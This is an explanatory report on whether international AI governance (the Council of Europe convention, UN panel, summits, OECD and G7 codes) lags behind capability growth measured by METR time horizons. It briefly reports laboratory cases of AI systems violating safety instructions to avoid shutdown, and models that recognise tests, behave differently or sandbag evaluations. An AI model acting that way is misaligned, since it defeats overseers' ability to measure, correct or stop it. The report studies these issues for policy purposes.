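# AI capabilities and international governance: the claimed gap, and the states and companies outside global initiatives

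## What international AI frameworks exist, and what does it mean to be outside one?

International AI governance consists of the treaties, declarations, principles, codes and standing forums through which states, and sometimes companies, try to agree on how people should build and use AI. The first agreements with wide membership date from 2019. Most of the rest followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) says the release set off a flood of initiatives in national governments, multilateral organisations and ad hoc coalitions.

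UN bodies, expert panels and some AI developers now argue that these efforts are falling behind because AI systems improve faster than countries can agree on rules for them. Many writers call this the governance gap. They add that several of the most important states and companies have stayed out of existing agreements. Whether that is true depends partly on what there is to join, and joining a treaty means something different from endorsing a summit declaration or attending a UN meeting.

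### How states and companies join

A binding treaty creates legal duties only for states that complete several steps. After negotiators settle a text, a government signs it to declare that it intends to join. Under the general law of treaties, signing obliges the state to do little more than avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state then ratifies the treaty by completing whatever its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and depositing a document that confirms its consent. The treaty's duties apply only once it enters into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications.

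The European Union (EU) took twenty months after signing to ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation of 46 states. The EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024. The European Parliament approved it on 11 March 2026, a vote that the Council of Europe (2026) described as one step in the EU's internal procedure, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026.

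Soft law (principles, recommendations, codes) involves little of this. Governments adopt a text at a meeting, or notify an organisation that they adhere to it, and a state that later ignores the text breaks no law. Summit declarations are even less formal. The host circulates a document and other governments add their names, sometimes after the summit has ended. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit this way, according to the Indian ministry quoted in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

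Companies cannot sign treaties, but they can make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to make. Governments do not have to join a UN forum. All 193 member states belong to the General Assembly and may attend the forums it sets up, so a government can be outside one only by opposing it or not attending.

### Four senses of "outside"

Some states were never invited to take part. Seven countries and the EU produced the G7's code for AI developers without asking other states to help negotiate it. The Council of Europe convention excludes states more explicitly. Under the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024), only the organisation's members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft the convention may sign. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* names eleven such non-members: Argentina,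 Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. That leaves about 137 of the UN's 193 members unable to sign. They can accede only by invitation, after the treaty has entered into force, and with the consent of every existing party.

Six of the eleven drafting states (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) could join the convention but had not signed it by October 2026, according to the status table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. About 118 countries took part at New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), and 89 endorsed the declaration, so roughly thirty attended without endorsing it. Some governments refuse publicly and give reasons, while others are slow or have no view, and the lists of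 names don't distinguish between them.

Signing without ratifying is possible only with treaties. Twenty of the convention's 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, have not ratified it.

The remaining possibility is that a state or company joins a framework and then doesn't comply. Proving this requires a standard precise enough to breach and someone able to detect the breach, and most AI frameworks provide neither. A promise to promote trustworthy AI, for example, is so vague that it is difficult to break. The scarcity of proven violations is therefore poor evidence that members are complying.

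Confusing these stages produces large errors. Kerry and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that 46 member states and 36 others had signed the convention, but twenty months later the treaty table listed 21 signatories in total. The mistake may have arisen because all 46 members took part in the drafting.

### The civilian initiatives in date order

Of the initiatives below, only the Council of Europe convention sets binding rules for AI, and none carries a penalty for states or companies that don't comply.

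| Initiative | Form | Who is in | Position in late 2026 | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019), with a G20 version the same year | Soft law | 47 adherents at the 2024 revision, including the EU; G20 members for the G20 text | In use | Tracking of national policies |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Soft law | UNESCO's member states, 193 at adoption | In use | Periodic reports by members |
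| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Voluntary code for developers | G7 and EU as authors; companies take part one by one | Reporting framework updated in May 2026 | Companies' own published reports |
| AI summits (since 2023) | Declarations | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund at New Delhi | Next in Geneva (2027) and the United Arab Emirates (2028) | None |
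| Network of government testing institutes (2024) | Technical cooperation | Nine countries and the EU | First joint guidance in 2026 | None |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | Binding treaty | 21 signatories, one ratification | Not in force | Reports to other parties and national oversight bodies, once in force |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | UN forum | All 193 UN members; 40 experts on the Panel | First report and first session in July 2026 | None |

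The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked governments in 2019 to promote AI that respects human rights, is transparent and robust, and has someone accountable for it. The G20 adopted the substance of these principles within weeks, which brought in China, India and Russia, none of them OECD members. UNESCO's Recommendation addresses similar topics in more detail and includes more countries, because UNESCO's General Conference adopts such texts on behalf of all its members. Both efforts gained broad support easily because governments agreed on values and kept the choice of how to pursue them.

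The G7's Hiroshima process, named after the city that hosted the 2023 summit, is aimed directly at companies. Through its code, the G7 asks developers of the most advanced systems to test for risks before and after release, report incidents and secure their models. The OECD runs a framework through which developers can publish accounts of what they do. Political interest in the process may have cooled. The G7 updated the OECD framework at a ministerial meeting in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from their June summit in Évian did not mention the process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The code remains in place because leaders do not have to renew it.

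The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 with a meeting about the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Membership has roughly tripled since the first summit, and the subject has widened. The New Delhi Declaration consists of voluntary principles under seven headings, including access to AI, human capital and energy efficiency (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026).

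Counts of its supporters differ slightly. The Indian ministry gives 91 countries and organisations, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU. The extra supporter in the ministry's count is probably the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that appears on the published list.

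Each host of the AI summits sets its own agenda, and the series has no permanent staff. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argue that this limits the summits' influence on policy. They propose a permanent secretariat and two tracks of participation, so that wider attendance does not crowd out work on frontier systems. Switzerland, the next host, wants the 2027 Geneva summit to address international law and commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

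At the Seoul summit, the United States launched a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and the network has continued since. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the network's founders as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement behind the idea but were not among the initial members.

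The membership has not changed since, but the group dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The network works on methodology. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capabilities. Members have only stated intentions to each other, and the founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes uses the phrases "we intend" and "we plan".

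### The Council of Europe convention

The convention requires each party to ensure that activities across the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must have measures on dignity, transparency, oversight and accountability, and must manage risk throughout a system's life. According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, managing risk involves monitoring for harm, documenting risks, and testing systems before first use and again after significant changes.

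Each party decides how far the convention reaches private companies. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to firms acting for them. For other private companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", and it declares on joining whether it will apply the convention's own principles or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the convention. The declarations made so far differ, with Norway choosing to apply the principles to private actors and Ukraine choosing other measures. The EU will rely on its existing AI Act, so ratification probably changes little for firms that already sell there.

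Three exclusions narrow the convention's scope further. It does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights. This third exclusion matters most for the governance gap because frontier models go through months of training and internal testing before they are available for use.

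Once in force, the convention would have the most developed follow-up process of any framework in the table. Parties would report to a Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of their representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each would also need an independent domestic body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. External enforcement would be much weaker. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention has no court, inspectors or sanctions of its own, and any party may leave on little more than three months' notice.

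The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database showed only the EU's, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state. The four still needed are most likely to come from the fifteen member states that have signed. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even four ratifications in December 2026 would not bring it into force until 1 April 2027. Signatures are also still arriving slowly. Albania's, in June 2026, was the twenty-first, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

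### The UN Panel and Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies have the widest membership but, by design, no authority over anyone. Both grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created them without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts both to non-military AI.

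The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution and no UN employees. They must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they synthesise existing research in one report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, gives their term as February 2026 to February 2029. When the Panel presented its first report in July 2026, its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs argued recommendations would politicise the evidence.

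The political body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. They discuss safety, human rights, open models, the compatibility of national rules, and help for countries that lack computing power and skills. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest the mandate comes to negotiation. The Assembly gave neither body new money. The UN Secretariat supports them from existing resources, and states and private donors may contribute.

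All UN members belong to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but about thirty were absent from its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). In the written consultations beforehand, Tanner and colleagues note, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. The second session is in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

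### Newer groupings around China and the United States

Two further projects have members but little track record so far. One is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Such an agreement is ordinarily a treaty, but the duties it creates tend to concern the organisation itself, such as dues and voting, more than how members handle AI.

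The American counterpart, Pax Silica, dates from December 2025 and covers supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its declaration is non-binding and had 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, is not one of the 24 but endorsed the Pax Silica principles through its own joint statement.

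## How fast are AI capabilities growing compared with international rule-making?

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the Panel's first report, endorses the idea of a governance gap, stating that AI capabilities "are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". This comparison takes some care because no single scale measures both speeds. Researchers can estimate how quickly AI systems improve at certain tasks, which is a growth rate. The nearest equivalent for international rules is a delay, the number of months governments need to turn a proposal into something that operates.

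### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The most widely quoted growth rate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR reports each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary test scores are hard to interpret. A model that rises from 60% to 70% on an exam has improved, but nobody can tell from the score what work it can now do.

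METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps, then attempt each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

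METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

Here L is the task's length for a human, H is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the formula gives a success probability of one half, whatever the value of b. The horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can run on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

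A single horizon also hides how much a model's results vary among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When Kwa and colleagues published the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Four months earlier, the United Nations Panel had given a doubling time of four to seven months and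 expected agents to manage days-long programming tasks "soon".

### How reliable is the trend?

METR has changed its tasks since 2025 because models kept nearing the limit of what the tasks could measure. In January 2026 it enlarged the set and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured (METR, 2026). The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. Within weeks, the best models were close to the limit of the enlarged set too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American developer Anthropic. In May METR began to warn that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

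Measuring anything longer required longer tasks, which are expensive. Timing two experts on each of fifty 30-hour tasks would take 3,000 hours of skilled work.

The 50-minute figure and the 27-hour figure therefore rest on different tasks. Taken at face value, they imply 32-fold growth in twenty months, or a doubling about every four months. A 3.6-month doubling time would have produced 47-fold growth and a horizon near 39 hours. The discrepancy is modest for data of this kind, but it shows how much the estimates can depend on the choice of tasks.

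Cotra's forecasts are hard to check for the same reason. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, but the tasks had become harder in between, so it doesn't show whether she was right to change her mind.

Outside analysts have mostly found the growth rate more robust than the horizons. METR treats its human timings as exact, although some come from only a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.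 The trend could still be biased too if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raised a different problem, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about two to thirty minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that two-to-thirty-minute range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Growth since March 2025 has been above the range, so the correction mainly affects the interpretation of earlier growth.

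There is also some evidence that the pace is rising because developers use AI to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders, including governments, cannot check the estimate.

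### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Scores on exam-style benchmarks have risen quickly too. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. By the end of 2025, the best models solved about 40% of the problems in its main set.

The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and software rewards correct answers. Mathematics suits this method because a computer can check many of the answers. The method works less well where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, so Epoch AI warned that the acceleration may not be general.

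Results on open-ended work are much weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another exercise, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them were at the top of its index of benchmark scores.

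Part of the difference comes from the setting. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project. An employee who knows the project would often be quicker. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

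OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents, which allows a rough comparison with METR's figures. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A success rate just under half on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

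Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is far larger when time horizons are compared at 80% success instead of 50%. For September 2026, a projection from benchmark scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours was reconstructed by converting scores on a separate index into time horizons, so the ratios are better evidence against that kind of projection than against METR's measurements.

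For comparing AI progress with rule-making, the size of this difference matters less than whether it is growing. If real work were always ten times harder for AI than METR's tasks, horizons on both would still double at the same rate. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at different absolute levels. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026, though five months of data from one company is thin evidence. If the pattern continues, the 3.6-month doubling time will apply only to checkable tasks, and the horizon for ordinary research work will double more slowly.

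### How long international agreements take

A UN advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI in September 2024. The General Assembly created the panel eleven months later, and its members took their seats six months after that. The panel published its first report 22 months after the recommendation.

The Council of Europe convention has taken longer. It opened for signature in September 2024, and 27 months later it is still not in force. Even on the fastest schedule, it would take effect in April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened, and governments might not see each other's first reports on carrying it out until 2029. These periods exclude the time states spent negotiating the text.

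Governments have moved much faster on agreements that create no legal duties or permanent institution. The G20 took up the OECD's principles within weeks. The G7 launched its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published the code for developers that October. Each AI summit since Bletchley has produced a declaration by its closing day or soon after. Measuring the gap by treaties alone therefore overstates how slow international cooperation is.

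### A worked comparison

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, its growth over any period is:

growth = 2^(t/d)

Here t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time, both in months. Over the 27 months since the convention opened, a doubling time of seven months gives 2^(27/7), or about 14-fold growth, and one of 3.6 months gives 2^(27/3.6), or about 180-fold. The same calculation works for the other delays.

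| Period | Months | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel: recommendation to creation | 11 | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| UN Panel: recommendation to first report | 22 | 9-fold | 70-fold |
| Convention: opening to December 2026 | 27 | 14-fold | 180-fold |
| Convention: opening to earliest entry into force | 31 | 22-fold | 390-fold |

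The results differ so widely because the doubling time is in the exponent. Halving it squares the growth factor. An error of about 10% either way can mean the difference between a doubling time of 3.2 months, which gives about 350-fold growth over 27 months, and one of 4 months, which gives about 110-fold. Small disagreements about METR's curve can therefore produce very different estimates of how far behind the rules are.

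METR's measurements suggest growth of between 14-fold and 180-fold. If the best model had a 50-minute horizon in March 2025 and horizons had been doubling every seven months, the best horizon in September 2024 was about 28 minutes. Growth from 28 minutes to 27 hours is nearly 60-fold. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of tasks, but it suggests that the 180-fold figure is too high, since that figure assumes the latest and fastest rate for the whole period.

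These multiples don't measure danger, because harm depends on what the tasks are and who is using the model. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model could cross a dangerous threshold in biology with no visible change in its time horizon. A model could also improve greatly at routine programming without giving anyone a new way to hurt people.

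A 50% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can attack thousands of computers, but a hospital could not use a system that unreliable for diagnosis.

The risk of losing control of an AI model depends on whether it follows instructions, what access people give it, and whether anyone can notice and stop it if it misbehaves. The United Nations Panel treats these problems as serious, and reports laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Time horizons come from different experiments, which test whether a model can do a task, and a highly capable model may be easy or hard to control.

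International rules can also remain adequate without growing 60-fold, as horizons have. A duty to test models before release works as well for a model with a 27-hour horizon as for one with a 50-minute horizon, provided that someone has suitable tests. Rules go out of date when legislators tie them to a particular technique, or when regulators lack the staff and expertise to apply them to newer systems. The months that a treaty takes are a real drawback, but how much they matter depends on how well its terms suit the AI systems that exist when it is finished.

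### What experts think keeps rules current

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European specialists what would make AI regulation last. They ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds used to map disagreements about policy as well as agreements. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, and 29 people took part overall. Participants rated how likely and how desirable possible developments were, then explained their answers.

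The participants broadly agreed that the durability of AI rules would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical detail. This goes against a common view in Brussels, where officials have relied on technology-neutral wording and on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision. Ojanen and colleagues also found that participants considered the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, less likely to happen.

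If enforcement matters most, the time a treaty takes should be counted until it can be enforced, not just until it enters into force. The convention will do little until each party has given an independent body the powers and money to oversee it, and that could take years more. The quick voluntary agreements do even worse by this measure because no authority exists to enforce them.

The survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of expert opinion. Only one in seven of the people invited took part, and 12 answered both rounds. Two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The 18% who expected extreme risks from AI within two decades were four of 22 respondents. The questions mainly concerned EU policy. Participants answered before the Council of Europe convention opened for signature and before METR published its first time horizons, so some may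 have since changed their minds about how much speed matters.

### Does capability set the pace of effects?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how soon society feels the effects will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still have to wait for clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they argued that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind innovation.

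On this view, time horizons are a poor measure of how soon most rules are needed. A law on AI in hospitals or courts has to be in place before those institutions depend on AI, which may be long after a model can first do the work. Two or three years for a treaty is less alarming if adoption takes a decade. The argument fits the Council of Europe convention particularly well, because the convention deals largely with how public authorities and companies use AI.

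The weak results on open-ended work support their case. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks without them. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Much of the work inside organisations is also open-ended, so agents with a long time horizon on METR's tasks will not quickly change the workplace.

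The United Nations Panel offers some evidence to the contrary. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas the internet took about 15 years after the World Wide Web arrived to reach a billion. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. These numbers show that people can start using AI very quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly organisations can, because a hospital that wants to rely on a chatbot must change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

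A more serious objection is that some effects do not depend on slow organisations. Criminals already use AI to help with cyberattacks, as the Panel notes, and they don't need a regulator's approval or a new procurement policy. AI developers also face few such delays, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic comes from this use. For misuse by individuals and AI research inside companies, capability is probably a much better guide to when effects will appear than adoption across the economy. The convention also does least in these areas, given its exemption for research and development.

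Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm when a model is misused or fails. They also think existing institutions need serious reform, and they do not conclude that governments can wait. Their argument about slow organisations also applies to governments, which took 17 months to go from recommending the UN Panel to seating its members.

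## Why would international rules fall behind?

Seventeen months is a long time to set up a panel, and the delay has several possible explanations that call for different remedies. Faster procedures would help if the problem is only that lawmaking is slow. They would do little if governments cannot find out what AI systems can do, and nothing if the most important states do not want an agreement.

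### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The most familiar explanation is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Larry Downes, who writes on technology and business, argues that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Legislators draft rules for current technology, then spend years negotiating them. Developers keep working in the meantime, so the finished rules may fit an older technology or not cover the new one at all.

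The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, but ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and legislators had to add generative AI to the text before adopting it in 2024. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) treats those hurried additions as a sign of how hard it is to legislate carefully for an accelerating technology.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the more technical example of some rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Training compute was a reasonable guide to capability while most improvement came from larger training runs. Developers can now also improve a model's answers by letting the trained model compute for longer on each question, which a training threshold does not count. A model below the threshold may therefore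 be more capable than legislators expected.

Faster legislatures would ease the pacing problem but would not solve the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built products on the technology, people depend on it, and changing it has become expensive.

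AI models can be hard to change quickly after release. According to Bengio and colleagues, a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so correcting a fault can disrupt many services at once. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are even harder to change. The United Nations Panel notes that their producers cannot withdraw access, monitor use or step in when someone misuses them.

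Regulators have erred by acting too early and by acting too late. Chesterman cites American stem-cell research, which fell behind after a moratorium in 2001, and social media, which governments left alone for two decades before struggling with its harms. Collingridge's dilemma therefore predicts mistakes, including rules that come too early, more than it predicts lateness.

### The evidence dilemma

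Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that some harms appear only after large numbers of people have used a model. Researchers then need time to collect data and publish, and developers may have replaced the model by then. If policymakers act before the evidence is firm, they may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed. The United Nations Panel also calls this an evidence dilemma, and warns that the evidence may arrive too late to inform a decision.

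The agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the earlier report.

However, tests do miss some harms. In one study that Bengio and colleagues discuss, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a regulator who checked only the scores would have had no warning.

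The shortage of evidence is much worse for some risks than for others. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from an organisation based in Beijing, compares the evidence for five groups of risk. It finds many recorded incidents of AI-assisted fraud and cyberattack. For catastrophic risks, such as losing control of highly autonomous systems, the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. The incident records come from media reports, so they partly reflect press interest, but they amply show that the problem exists. The evidence dilemma can therefore explain why governments hesitate over catastrophic risks, but it explains poorly why there are no binding international rules on AI-assisted fraud.

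Better evidence might not be enough. Chesterman points out that scientists largely agree about climate change, yet governments still find it difficult to act.

Weak evidence does not always prevent action. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The United Nations Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It describes several ways to get evidence sooner, including tests in simulated working environments, methods for examining a model's internal activity, and monitoring after release.

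### Information asymmetry in safety testing

Some of the evidence already exists, but developers hold it. They know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up in training and how the model performed in internal tests, while outsiders see much less. According to the United Nations Panel, companies largely design the methods for their own evaluation, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. Some laws now require disclosure, but AI has no equivalent of the independent assessment that is standard for medicines and aircraft.

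Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure. But secrecy means that outsiders often study an older product, because leading companies have more capable models in-house than they have released. Almost no one else can afford to repeat the work independently. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

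Even with full disclosure, regulators would have to rely on unreliable tests. Benchmarks saturate as the best models approach the maximum score, as METR's tasks did. Models may also have memorised the answers from their training data. Some can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In experiments, models have also performed below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score on a test of dangerous skills could therefore mean that a model lacks those skills or that it is sandbagging.

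These faults mislead developers as well as governments. A law can force a company to hand over its test results, but the results will still be unreliable if the tests aren't valid.

Outsiders have gained some insight into advanced AI systems. Open-weight models let independent researchers study capable systems directly, and the UK AI Security Institute has published findings from evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. However, secrecy is a further obstacle to agreements between states. Each party to a treaty would want to confirm that developers in other countries were complying, but some forms of verification would require access to model parameters and training methods that companies and governments want to protect.

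### Shortage of technical staff

Disclosure is useful only to governments whose staff can interpret it. The United Nations Panel says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change and adapt their rules to it. A ministry without such staff has to rely on developers' own accounts of their models. It will probably write general rules because it cannot specify a test, and it will struggle to check whether anyone complies.

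The World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks, using 22 indicators in six areas and public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. This suggests that governments find it easier to create an office for AI than to give it the means to inspect AI systems. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for limiting what deployed systems could do. High-income countries were better prepared overall.

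The assessment is limited evidence of a staff shortage. It records published arrangements and does not count or test the people who carry them out. The sample covers about an eighth of UN members, and the report warns against using it to rank countries. Its contributors include Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, as well as Western academics and researchers.

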